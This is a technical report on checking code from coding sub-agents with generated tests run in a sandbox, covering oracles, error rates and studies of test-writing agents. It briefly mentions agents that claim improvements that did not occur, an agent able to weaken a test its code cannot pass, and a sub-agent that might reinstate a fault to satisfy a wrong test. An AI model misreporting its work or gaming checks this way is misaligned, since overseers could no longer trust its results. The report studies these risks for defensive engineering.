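# Checking the output of coding sub-agents with generated tests run in a sandbox

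## What a verification gate is and the terms needed to follow it

A verification gate is a check that a piece of work must pass before the next step of a process may use it. When AI writes software, the check usually consists of running the code. An agent is a language model that can call tools and act over many steps, and some systems split a programming job among several of them. One agent, or a fixed program, plans the job and hands out the parts. Each agent that receives a part is a sub-agent. A validation agent then writes tests for the code that a sub-agent returns and has them run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited files, network access, time and memory. If the code fails, it goes back for another attempt.

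Each part needs checking because errors compound. Dijkstra observed in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that if each component of a program is correct with probability p, a program of N components is correct with probability roughly p^N. A program of twenty functions, each 95% likely to be correct, has about a 36% chance of being correct.

An agent's report on its own work is a poor substitute for a check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites Mehta's analysis of 1,750 agent runs, in which one model submitted an answer every time but solved 44% of the tasks. It also describes an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent claimed an improvement in each of 54 rounds. A gate that relied on the agent's verdict let all 54 through, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative.

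### One job from start to finish

Suppose a coordinating agent needs a function that merges overlapping intervals. The task description asks for the fewest closed intervals that together cover exactly the same points as the input. A closed interval includes both of its endpoints, so [1,3] and [3,5] share the point 3 and should become [1,5]. A sub-agent returns this:

```python
def merge(intervals):
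    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
            last_start, last_end = merged[-1]
            merged[-1] = (last_start, max(last_end, end))
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

The function sorts the intervals and loops through them, extending the last one whenever the next starts before it ends. The fault is the `<` in the fourth line, which should be `<=`. For [1,3] and [3,5], the comparison `3 < 3` is false, so the code leaves the two intervals separate.

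The validation agent now writes three unit tests. A unit test is a short program that calls a piece of code with chosen inputs and checks the result:

```python
def test_separate():
    assert merge([(1, 2), (4, 6)]) == [(1, 2), (4, 6)]

def test_overlapping():
    assert merge([(1, 4), (2, 6)]) == [(1, 6)]

def test_touching():
    assert merge([(1, 3), (3, 5)]) == [(1, 5)]
```

The sandbox runs all three tests. The first two pass and the third fails, so the gate rejects the code and the sub-agent gets the error message. The sub-agent changes `<` to `<=`, the sandbox runs the tests again, all three pass, and the coordinating agent receives the function. The third test is an example of fault detection because it fails on the faulty code and passes on a correct version. A test that fails on both detects nothing about the code. If the repair had failed, the sub-agent could have tried again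 until it used up its retry budget, which is the number of further attempts the system allows after a failed check.

*AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to this one. A Planner breaks the job into steps, a Coder writes the code, and a Tester writes tests for typical uses, edge cases and errors. If the sandbox run fails, a Debugger uses the code and the error output to write a corrected version, and the sandbox runs the same tests again. The Debugger can make up to three attempts.

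The paper's stated principle is that every change must survive execution before it moves on, but its printed algorithm is less strict. If the code still fails after three retries, the job continues with the failing code, and another language model, the Critic, reads the record and gives the final verdict, so the test result is only advisory. Jarmak uses "gate" in a stricter sense, to mean a check that can stop work from propagating and whose verdict is outside the control of the agent that produced the work.

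### What a pass proves and what a failure proves

If the validation agent had written only the first two tests, the faulty function would have passed with no sign of a problem. Dijkstra argued that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a hardware circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a sample, which may miss a whole class of critical cases.

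More tests help only with faults that those tests could expose. For example, a hundred tests on intervals that never touch provide no more information about how the code handles shared endpoints than two such tests.

A failure is firmer evidence, provided that the test itself is right. The part of a test that specifies the right result is called the oracle. In the third test above, the oracle is the expected value `[(1, 5)]`. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle more broadly as any procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of determining the correct behaviour for a given input.

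A few lines of code can generate random intervals indefinitely, but somebody has to know what the function should return for them, and this is the hard part of testing. For example, given [1,2] and [3,4], a validation agent that treats intervals as ranges of whole numbers may expect [1,4], since no whole number lies between 2 and 3. Under the task description that is wrong, because 2.5 belongs to neither interval. The test fails on correct code, and a sub-agent that trusts it will break a working function. The validation agent may also share the sub-agent's misreading and expect [1,3] and [3,5] to stay separate. That test passes the faulty function and fails the correct one.

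Some oracles take very little work to create. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, distinguish the implicit oracle, which covers crashes and other errors that are wrong under any specification, from the general oracle, the true expected behaviour, which is often vague or unstated. The implicit oracle misses the fault in the merge function because the function never crashes. Other easy checks use known relationships between results, such as that reordering the input should not affect the output and that merging an already merged list should change nothing, but the faulty function passes both of these. A check that no two intervals in the output share a point would catch the fault, but anyone who thinks of that check already understands that intervals sharing an endpoint should be merged.

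Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured how often models write valid test inputs and correct oracles. They had four models from 2024 write ten tests for each problem in two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were right. It got every expected output right for only 59% of the problems, and that share ranged from 44% to 59% across the four models and both collections.

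If the mistakes had been independent, a suite of ten tests, each with an 89.8% chance of being right, would have been entirely right only about a third of the time. So the wrong answers cluster on certain problems, as you would expect if a model sometimes misunderstands a whole task. These models are old, and their successors are much stronger. But I still expect inputs to be easier than outputs, because a valid input only has to follow the input rules, while finding the right output requires solving the problem.

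Some systems allow changes to the test, because the test itself may be wrong. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent writes the tests before the code and may revise either after a failure. This protects correct code from bad tests, but it also lets the agent weaken a good test that its code cannot pass.

### What counts as correct

To measure how well a gate works, a study needs another way to decide whether the code is correct. Most studies use reference tests, the hidden tests a benchmark uses to judge the final code. A language model writes generated tests during the job. The agents never see the reference tests, so only the generated tests can guide their work.

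Reference tests stand in for what Barr and colleagues call the ground truth, an imagined oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody has except in the most trivial cases. These tests still miss some incorrect code. Chen, Tao and colleagues found that 91.5% of GPT-4o's first attempts at MBPP passed the original reference tests, but 76.5% passed an extended version with 35 times as many tests.

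If the reference tests miss a fault, the study counts the faulty code as correct. It then scores a gate as right for passing that code and wrong for rejecting it.

### The four outcomes, α and β

Code is either correct or wrong, and the gate either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes:

| | All tests pass, gate accepts | A test fails, gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is correct** | True acceptance, rate β | False rejection, rate 1 − β |
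| **Code is wrong** | False acceptance, rate α | True rejection, rate 1 − α |

Each row adds up to 1. The rate α is the share of wrong code the gate accepts, and β is the share of correct code it accepts. A perfect gate has α = 0 and β = 1. A gate that accepts everything has α = β = 1, and one that decides by a fair coin toss has α = β = 1/2. Neither of these two gates distinguishes correct code from wrong code. A gate is informative only if β is larger than α.

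In the interval example, leaving out the test of touching intervals produces a false acceptance, and the test that expects [1,4] from [1,2] and [3,4] produces a false rejection. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. When code must pass every test, adding a test can lower α but can never raise β, and if the test's oracle is wrong, it may lower β substantially.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Soundness corresponds to α = 0 and completeness to β = 1, except that their definitions concern the behaviour that a test observes, while α and β concern the whole piece of code. Tests with flawless oracles can still let wrong code through, because they may not include the input that exposes the error.

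"False positive" has two opposite meanings in the literature, so error rates reported under that name may not be comparable. Chen, Tao and colleagues use it for wrong code that passes the tests, counting a pass as the positive result. Becker and colleagues use it for a test that fails although the code has no bug, counting a failure as the positive result. This report uses "false acceptance" for wrong code that passes and "false rejection" for correct code that fails.

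*Reflexion* (2023), an early system in which a model tests and retries its own code, reports false positive rates of 16.3% on MBPP and 1.4% on HumanEval. These are shares of the code that passed, so they are not α, which is a share of the wrong code, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a gate checks 100 functions, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and accepts 72 of the correct ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Wrong code makes up 14 of the 86 accepted functions, or 16.3%, but α is 14 out of 20, or 70%. If half of the functions had been wrong and β had stayed at 90%, the same 16.3% would have meant an α of about 18%.

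### Where the procedure came from

The idea of having a model test its own programs took shape in 2022 with *CodeT*, in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues had one model write many programs and many tests for the same problem, then used the agreement between them to pick a program. With the strongest model they tried, the share of HumanEval problems solved by a single chosen program rose from 47.0% to 65.8%, but the method did not repair faulty programs. Chen, Lin and colleagues added repair in 2023. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, they had a model run its code, explain it and rewrite it, using the unit tests that came with the task where there were any. On MBPP, the model saw one of the three tests for each problem, and the other two stayed hidden for scoring. *Reflexion* ran the repair loop on up to six tests that the model had written itself. With GPT-4, this raised the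 success rate on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0% but lowered it on MBPP from 80.1% to 77.1%, which the paper attributes to wrong code that passed the tests. Later that year, in *AgentCoder*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues had a separate agent write the tests from the task description without seeing the finished code, while a plain script ran them and sent any errors back to the programmer agent.

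## How a validation agent writes tests

A validation agent has to choose inputs for the code and then find the right result for each one.

### What the agent receives

At a minimum, the agent gets the task description and the interface, meaning the function's name, its arguments and what it should return. *CodeT* (Chen et al.) gave its models little more than this. The prompt contained the description, an empty function, a comment about checking the function's correctness and the word `assert`, which the model completed with an input and an expected output.

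*CodeT: Code Generation with Generated Tests* removed the worked examples from HumanEval's problem descriptions because they could reveal reference tests. With the examples restored, the share of problems solved by the program selected with generated tests rose from 65.8% to 74.8% for the strongest model, although the model's score without this selection hardly changed. A benchmark has to guard against such leaks, but in ordinary work a user's example is a test whose expected output can be trusted, so the validation agent should copy it into its suite.

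An agent that works inside a repository can also read the documentation, the existing tests and the code that calls the function. Some designs show it the function's own code, but the agent may then write tests that match whatever the code already does.

### Choosing the inputs

In AgentCoder, Huang and colleagues told the test-writing agent to cover basic inputs, edge cases and large inputs. One of their examples is a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. The agent wrote tests with ordinary lists, an empty list, a list of three identical numbers and a list of 100,000 numbers spaced 0.1 apart.

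The large input tests speed as well as correctness. AgentCoder's program for this task compares every pair of numbers, which means about five billion comparisons for a list of 100,000 with no close pair. That takes minutes in Python, so a sandbox with a limit of a few seconds would reject the program, even though the description sets no speed requirement.

The printed tests also get the boundary wrong. One expects "true" for the list 1.0, 2.5, 3.5, 5.0 and a threshold of 1.0, but the right answer is "false" because the closest two numbers are exactly 1.0 apart, not closer. Another wrongly expects "true" for three copies of 3.0 and a threshold of 0. The program, which a different agent wrote, has the same fault, using `<=` where the description calls for `<`. It therefore passes both of these wrong tests, and a correct program would fail them.

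Boundary cases are a good place to look for faults, but a test writer is also most likely to misread the task there. *QualityFlow* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose agents write, test and repair short programs. It reports that asking for tests of common cases led to more solved problems than asking for corner cases, but gives no figures. A likely reason is that a corner-case test with a wrong expected result does more harm than a missing test, at least when a repair agent trusts every failure.

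An agent can also look for code that the existing tests never run. *ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) does this when translating whole repositories from one programming language to another. A planning agent lists every function in the project. After the translation, a validation agent runs the developers' tests and writes new ones for the listed functions they miss. Across 118 projects, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the model, the new tests raised average coverage from 70.8% to 85.4%. Two people inspected 502 of the new tests and judged that 71.1% ran code no earlier test had reached.

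Coverage shows only that the code ran. One project in that study, a library that splits personal names into parts, had a test that fed in "I am a Popsicle" and checked only that the parser did not crash. A faulty translation passed this test, and only a stricter check that compared the full name with the correct value caught it.

In *TDD-Agent*, when the code passes its tests, a prompt suggests that the agent strengthen or expand them, and the agent decides whether to do so or stop.

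### Where the expected result comes from

An assertion such as `assert merge([(1, 3), (3, 5)]) == [(1, 5)]` may be based on a sentence in the task description or on a guess, and it deserves much more trust in the first case. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, therefore sorted 83 studies by the main evidence a person would cite to defend a test's verdict. That evidence was a written description of the intended behaviour in 35 studies, the existing code or its tests in 17, and only the model's own knowledge in another 17. People supplied the criteria in seven studies, while five used another implementation and two used an earlier version of the program.

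For a validation agent, the practical options compare as follows:

| Source of the expected result | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted output | Any fault that the chosen inputs expose | The model may misread the task or miscalculate |
| General property | Faults that break the property, over many inputs | Wrong code can satisfy a weak property |
| Another implementation | Any difference in behaviour | Usually there is none, and it may share the fault |
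| Old version of the program | Unintended changes | Old bugs survive, and intended changes look like faults |
| Bug report | The reported fault | It covers little else |

**Predicted output.** The model reads the description and works out the expected output for a particular input, either by reasoning in text or by writing its own solution and running it. Running a solution avoids arithmetic mistakes, but a wrong solution produces a wrong expected value. *DuET* (2026) combines the two methods. It runs generated code, has a language model step through pseudocode, and uses a vote to decide between their answers. This should help when the model makes a mistake in one method. It helps much less when the model has misunderstood the description, since both methods start from the same reading.

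**General property.** A property is a statement that must hold for every valid input, so the agent does not need to know the exact answer for any of them. A property-based test has a generator, which draws random inputs, and an oracle, which checks the property on each result. For the interval function, a test might look like this, using the Python library Hypothesis:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

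interval = st.tuples(st.integers(0, 20), st.integers(0, 20)).map(sorted)

@given(st.lists(interval))
def test_merge(xs):
    out = sorted(merge(xs))
    for left, right in zip(out, out[1:]):
        assert left[1] < right[0]
    for k in range(41):
        x = k / 2
        in_input = any(a <= x <= b for a, b in xs)
        in_output = any(a <= x <= b for a, b in out)
        assert in_input == in_output
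```

The first assertion requires a gap between neighbouring intervals in the output. The second checks, at every half step from 0 to 20, that the input and output cover the same points. Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default and reduces any failing input to a smaller one. For the version with `<`, the smallest failing input is two copies of [0,0], which the function leaves separate.

Both assertions are necessary, because a function that always returned an empty list would pass the first. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* that a sorting function that drops elements still returns an ordered list.

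In one study, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 wrote property-based tests for ten widely used programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the Clang compiler. For 78% of the tests, the program's documentation stated the property being tested. Maintainers have confirmed that 65 of the bugs the tests revealed are real and new. Most test failures were false alarms, though. In a random sample of 30 failures, 9 were real bugs, which puts the true share somewhere between 17% and 48%. The share should be higher for a validation agent, because a sub-agent's first draft has many more bugs than these mature programs.

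If a second program does the same job, the validation agent can run both on the same input and compare the results. This works best when translating code, because the original program defines what the new one should do. ReCodeAgent's validation agent writes its extra tests in both languages, runs them on both programs and requires matching behaviour. It reports failures to the translating agent, for up to five rounds.

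The finished translations passed 86.5% of the developers' tests, which Ibrahimzada and colleagues held back for scoring. Removing the validation agent lowered the pass rate by 30.3 percentage points, more than removing either the analysing or the planning agent. The validation agent also runs the developers' translated tests and diagnoses failures, so the share of this difference due to generated tests is unknown. In the end, 99.6% of the generated tests passed. The researchers take this as a good sign, but it could equally mean that many of the tests are easy to pass.

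Most sub-agents write new code that has no second implementation to compare it with, but the validation agent can write one. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, the agent used the manual for cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule, to write a 92-line Python model of the program. According to the manual, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day starting from Sunday. The agent's model listed no runs on Mondays, but cronie's own tool listed one, which exposed a bug. This worked because the manual was precise and the agent wrote its model independently of cronie. Mughal and Bilal rank references by their independence and put agreement among programs written by the same language model at the bottom.

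When the task is to change code without changing its behaviour, for example to make it faster, the old version can supply every expected result. The agent runs both versions on thousands of random inputs and investigates each difference. But if the old version wrongly leaves touching intervals separate, the expected results will too, and a sub-agent that fixes the bug will fail the test. The agent therefore needs to know which differences the change is supposed to make.

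### Tests from bug reports

A bug report contains an input and a complaint about the result. Suppose a user reports that `merge([(1, 3), (3, 5)])` returns two intervals instead of one. The validation agent turns this report into a test and runs it on the current code. The test must fail, or the agent has not reproduced the bug. After the repair, the same test must pass.

The first run, on the code before the repair, removes tests that have nothing to do with the bug. The second, on the repaired code, removes tests that fail for unrelated reasons, such as a misspelt function name. Some useless tests survive both runs. If the repair adds a helper function and the test calls it, the test fails before the repair because the helper is missing and passes afterwards even if the bug remains. The agent therefore has to check that the error message from the first run matches the bug report.

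A benchmark can run the test a second time on a known correct repair, but during a real job the only repair available is the one being tested. Suppose a user complains that the code returns [1,2] and [3,4] separately, even though the task description requires this. An agent that accepts the complaint writes a test that expects them to be merged into [1,4], and the sub-agent changes the code to match. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, but both the test and the new code are wrong.

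Even a correct test of this kind is narrow, because code that handles the reported input as a special case would pass it. The agent should add a few similar inputs, and rerun the older tests to check whether the repair broke anything else.

### Filtering bad tests

The simplest filter removes tests that do not run. In *CodeT*, Chen and colleagues kept only syntactically valid tests, at most five from each of the model's answers. When a test fails, the agent from *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), which Naziri and colleagues evaluated, considers whether the failure is repeatable, whether real callers could supply that input, and whether the code is supposed to have the property being tested. If it decides the failure is a false alarm, it revises the test.

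QualityFlow has a separate checker for tests. The checker receives the task description and one test, works out the output step by step without seeing the program, and discards the test if its answer differs from the test's expected result. Hu and colleagues report that, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the MBPP exercises, the checker caught 79% of the wrong tests, but 39% of the tests it discarded were right. Their counts imply that it discarded about 84% of all the right tests and that filtering raised the share of wrong tests in the suite from 62% to 69%.

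Despite this, the share of MBPP problems solved rose from 93.4% to 94.2%, a gain of four problems out of 500. With the weaker Claude 3 Opus, the filter did improve the MBPP tests, cutting the share of wrong tests from 71% to 49%, and the system solved two more problems. In the other five comparisons with Opus, the checker lowered the score. The score changes are small and do not match the changes in test quality, so they provide little evidence about whether filtering helps.

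The paper also reports that 62% of generated tests are wrong, but this figure covers only tests that failed on programs the system had already rejected, and wrong tests are bound to be common in that group. Most of QualityFlow's success comes from another checker, which has a model simulate the program on the tests supplied with the task. The system solved 94.2% of MBPP problems with this checker and 80.2% without it. On MBPP the supplied tests are also the reference tests, so the result is not evidence about generated tests.

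### Letting programs and tests check each other

CodeT uses agreement to cope with unreliable tests. It runs every generated program on every generated test and groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. It then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, and submits any program from the highest-scoring group.

Suppose a model writes five versions of the interval function and four tests. Three versions use `<=`, which is correct, and two use `<`. One of the tests is wrong, because it expects touching intervals to stay separate:

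| | Separate intervals | Overlapping intervals | Touching, expects merge | Touching, expects no merge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three programs with `<=`** | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| **Two programs with `<`** | pass | pass | fail | pass | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The correct group wins, even though every program fails one test and a simple count of passes would give a tie. But if the model had written two correct programs and three faulty ones, the scores would be reversed and the system would submit the faulty function. More samples would not help if the model misreads the task 60% of the time, because the faulty group would become even more likely to win.

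Chen and colleagues assume that wrong programs differ from one another and so rarely end up in the same group. That is reasonable for random slips but not for misreadings of the task, which lead many programs to the same wrong behaviour. One HumanEval problem asks for a list sorted in an order that depends on the sum of its first and last values. Four programs added up the whole list instead, and their group ranked above a group of three correct programs. With the same model, 53 of the 164 problems had a correct program among the candidates but a wrong group ranked first. Chen and colleagues attribute about a fifth of these to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and untested corner cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the task.

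The number of programs in each group is still useful for ranking. On another problem, 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while 30 programs with a boundary error passed 226. Ranking by tests alone would have picked the incorrect programs. Across HumanEval, the strongest model solved 58.4% of problems when groups were ranked by tests alone, 55.9% by programs alone and 65.8% by both. For the weakest of the three OpenAI models evaluated, ranking by tests alone gave 29.9%, worse than the 33.5% it achieved with a single attempt and no tests.

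In practice, Chen and colleagues use the square root of the number of programs, so that a group's size counts for less. If four faulty programs pass two tests and two correct programs pass three, the plain score is 8 for the faulty group and 6 for the correct one. With the square root, the correct group scores higher, at about 4.2 to 4.0.

Grouping also works poorly when a task has several right answers. *B4* (2024), a mathematical treatment of the same selection problem, assumes that all correct programs pass the same tests. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives a counterexample, a task with more than one valid output for the same input, where both voting and checking against generated tests failed to find a correct program. Correct programs for such a task may give different outputs, so they split into small groups, and a test that expects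 one particular output rejects correct programs that give another. Checking a property of the output would be a better oracle here.

The same agreement can be used to filter tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a system that compares generated programs with generated tests and discards the tests that the comparison marks as invalid. This method has the same weakness, since a widely shared misreading of the task can make it discard the right test and keep the wrong one.

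### What AgentCoder found

AgentCoder is the best-known early test of giving the job of test writing to its own agent. Its three roles are a programmer, a test designer and a test executor, which is only a script. Huang and colleagues removed the roles in turn, using GPT-3.5, and measured the share of problems solved:

| Roles present | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | 61.0% | 47.9% |
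| Programmer and test designer | 64.0% | 62.3% |
| Programmer and test executor | 64.6% | 69.3% |
| All three | 79.9% | 89.9% |

With the test designer but no executor, the programmer read the tests and judged whether the code would pass. With the executor but no test designer, the script ran only the few examples in the task description. Adding either one alone increased the number of HumanEval problems solved by five or six out of 164, while adding both increased it by 31.

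Most of that gain came by the end of the first round of repair, when the full system solved 74.4% of HumanEval problems. Four more rounds raised this to 79.9%, which is nine more problems.

Huang and colleagues also had a single agent write the code and then the tests in one conversation. On HumanEval, 61.0% of its tests were correct, compared with 87.8% when separate agents wrote the code and the tests. The single agent's tests covered 72.5% of the lines in the benchmark's own solutions, compared with 87.5% for separate agents. The single agent solved 71.3% of the problems, while separate agents solved 79.9%.

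With GPT-4, the full system reached 96.3% on HumanEval and 91.8% on MBPP. The MBPP figure is doubtful because Hu and colleagues reran the published code and concluded that it counted a problem as solved if any of six programs passed, which is much easier than passing with a single submission.

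## Whether the test writer should see the code

A validation agent should write its first tests without seeing the code, because a model that reads faulty code tends to record the faulty behaviour as the expected result. Reading the code can still help the agent find inputs worth trying, but that can wait until the agent can no longer change the first tests.

### How an error passes from code to test

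Suppose the validation agent reads the interval function with the `<` fault and decides to test [1,3] and [3,5]. To find the expected result, it follows the code, which keeps the intervals separate, and writes:

```python
def test_touching():
    assert merge([(1, 3), (3, 5)]) == [(1, 3), (3, 5)]
```

The input could expose the fault, but the expected result comes from the faulty code, so the test passes and the gate accepts the code. If the sub-agent later fixes the fault by changing `<` to `<=`, this test will fail, and the sub-agent may put the fault back to make it pass.

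Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call this a fault-enforcing test. They run each test on a faulty and a correct version of the code, which gives four categories:

| Test of the interval function | Faulty code | Correct code | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3] and [3,5] become [1,5] | fails | passes | Fault-revealing |
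| [1,3] and [3,5] stay separate | passes | fails | Fault-enforcing |
| [1,4] and [2,6] become [1,6] | passes | passes | Weak |
| [1,2] and [3,4] become [1,4] | fails | fails | Invalid |

One study injected faults into 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries, and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was then shown the faulty code and wrote tests for the changed lines. Depending on the library, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests required the faulty behavior, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. In one SciPy case, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test required that error.

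The procedure made this result more likely, because the model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code. Many test generators work this way and discard any test that still fails. That makes sense for protecting working code against later changes, but a validation agent that kept only passing tests could never reject any code.

A model that reads the code may still write tests based on what it learned in training. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote tests for an altered program, and some failed because the model expected the results of the original algorithm, which it knew from training. This is a weakness by the study's standard, which defines correct behaviour as whatever the altered code does. In a validation agent, the same habit would expose faults in the code, but only in functions the model already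 knows well.

### The 2026 study of coding before testing

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how many faults go undetected when a model writes its tests after the code. To collect faulty programs, they first had models write ten programs for each task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, three collections of Python exercises, and ran them on the reference tests. They dropped programs that crashed or failed more than half of the tests. For each task, they kept the remaining faulty program that failed the fewest tests.

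Five models then wrote tests from the description alone, the description and the faulty code, or the code alone, each time in a new conversation. In another setup, the model wrote its tests in the same conversation as the code, as happens when a programmer asks an assistant for a function and then for tests. The researchers placed the chosen faulty program in that conversation as the model's own answer. Models could repair tests that did not compile, but they could not change an expected result to make a test pass. To judge fault detection, the researchers used the benchmark's solution as the correct version.

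Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. The table shows how many percentage points each setup with code in view fell below the description alone:

| Model | Description and code | Same conversation | Summary first | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
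| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| **Average** | **13.2** | **12.7** | **15.5** | **14.4** | **13.4** |

The last three columns show prompting methods that might have reduced the harm, but none closed the gap. The model summarised the code before testing it, reasoned about what to test, or questioned and corrected its tests afterwards.

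Detection was 15.1 points lower with the code alone than with the description alone. Adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points, a difference that was not statistically significant for any of the five models. When the models could see the code, they seem to have relied on it and made little use of the description.

The paper prints these gaps with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. A fall from 25% to 14% is a loss of 11 points, or 44% fewer detected faults. The paper's text gives average gaps of 11.7 points for the same conversation and 13.4 for step-by-step reasoning, but its figures for the five models average 12.7 and 14.4.

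Neither the number of tests nor line coverage explains the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it questioned its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the larger set detected fewer faults. Line coverage averaged between 95% and just over 99% for every model, whether the model saw only the description or also the code.

Konstantinou and colleagues say that a test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty and correct programs give different outputs, whatever result the test expects. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, even though they detected the most. So models that saw the code often chose better inputs but wrote the wrong expected results, as in the interval example.

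Tests written from the description alone did better even when the description was poorer. The researchers used three sets of reworded MBPP descriptions that left out or blurred information. Tests written from these alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written with the code in view.

The 25% and 14% apply to hard faults. The study removed crashes and easy faults and then chose the hardest remaining program for each task, so detection of ordinary faults is probably much higher. The tasks are also small, and the five models are not the strongest of 2026. Because the study kept only faulty programs, it does not measure how often tests written from the description would reject correct code. Its detection rates also differ from the share of faulty programs that a gate would stop, because a gate also rejects faulty code when an invalid test happens to fail.

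### What earlier studies found

The harm was smaller when the faults were chosen less selectively. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 11 models write tests for wrong programs drawn at random from models' answers to three collections of exercises. On average, tests written from the description alone detected 69% of the faults, compared with 63% for tests written from both the description and the faulty code, and 42% for tests written from the faulty code alone. The description therefore still helped a lot when the models could see the code. The choice of faults may explain part of the difference, because a model can more easily notice that code contradicts the description when the code is obviously wrong.

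Huang and colleagues also found that faulty code misled a model less when the model had written it. They measured test accuracy, the share of tests that pass on a correct program. Showing the model faulty instead of correct code lowered test accuracy by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere and by 8.5 points when the model had written it. The smaller drop is only partly reassuring, because a model that misread the task while coding may misread it again while testing, and its tests would then be wrong even if it had not seen the code.

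Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, studied how well models judge assertions separately from how well they write tests. They showed four models correct assertions from 24 Java projects, each with either the correct code or a version with an injected fault, and asked whether the assertion was right. Depending on the model and prompt, the models accepted the assertions 6 to 16 percentage points less often when the code was faulty. In another experiment, replacing descriptive test and variable names with labels such as `test0` and `var0` lowered accuracy by up to 15.4 percentage points, so some of a model's apparent knowledge of the intended behaviour comes from names.

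The problem also occurs with real bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) gives an example from a widely used Java library, whose `StringUtils.equals` function should treat "abc" as equal to a `StringBuilder` containing the same letters. A test generated from the buggy version encoded the faulty comparison as the expected result. When models wrote tests from buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to how many bugs the tests found.

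When the test writer doesn't see the code, the expected results follow the intended behaviour more closely. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote oracles for ten real bugs from plain-language requirements, and the oracles agreed more with the requirements than with the programs. But the researchers had written each requirement from the known fix, so it described the behaviour that the program got wrong. A validation agent rarely has a description that covers the faulty behaviour so directly.

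### What the agent can learn from the code

Some faults are hard to find from the description and interface alone. Suppose the sub-agent's function switches to a faster method for lists of more than 1,000 intervals, and only that method has a fault. Nothing in the description suggests trying 1,001 intervals, but a test writer who reads the code can see the threshold. Faults that depend on internal state are also hard to find. If the function stores earlier results to save time, a fault may appear only on a second call, after the caller has changed the list.

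In *TestPrism* (2026), experts examined 286 failed attempts at test writing by models from six families. They attributed 34.6% of the failures to gaps in coverage and 50.0% to faulty checks. Letting the test writer read the code could help with the gaps, but it could also make the faulty checks worse.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tested a design that aims for both benefits. A builder agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code wrote three small services, such as a room-booking system, and its own tests for them. A verifier using the same model in a fresh context wrote tests from the specification alone. The researchers froze these tests, then let the verifier read the code and add more. They also gave it the mutants (copies of the program with small deliberate changes) that its tests had failed to detect.

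The researchers then ran the tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults, repeating the whole procedure five times:

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% |
| Verifier, specification only | 90.6% |
| Verifier, code in view from the start | 93.7% |
| Verifier, specification first and code later | 95.4% |

When the verifier wrote tests both before and after seeing the code, 27 detections came only from the earlier tests and 7 came only from the later ones.

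All of the builder's programs were correct, so the verifier never read faulty code. The 93.7% therefore doesn't show whether a test writer that sees the code from the start would copy its faults into the tests. Seeing correct code is also of limited use to a gate, because there is no fault to catch. It can only help the agent avoid wrong tests, and in the study by Huang and colleagues it raised average test accuracy only from 72.4% to 73.9%.

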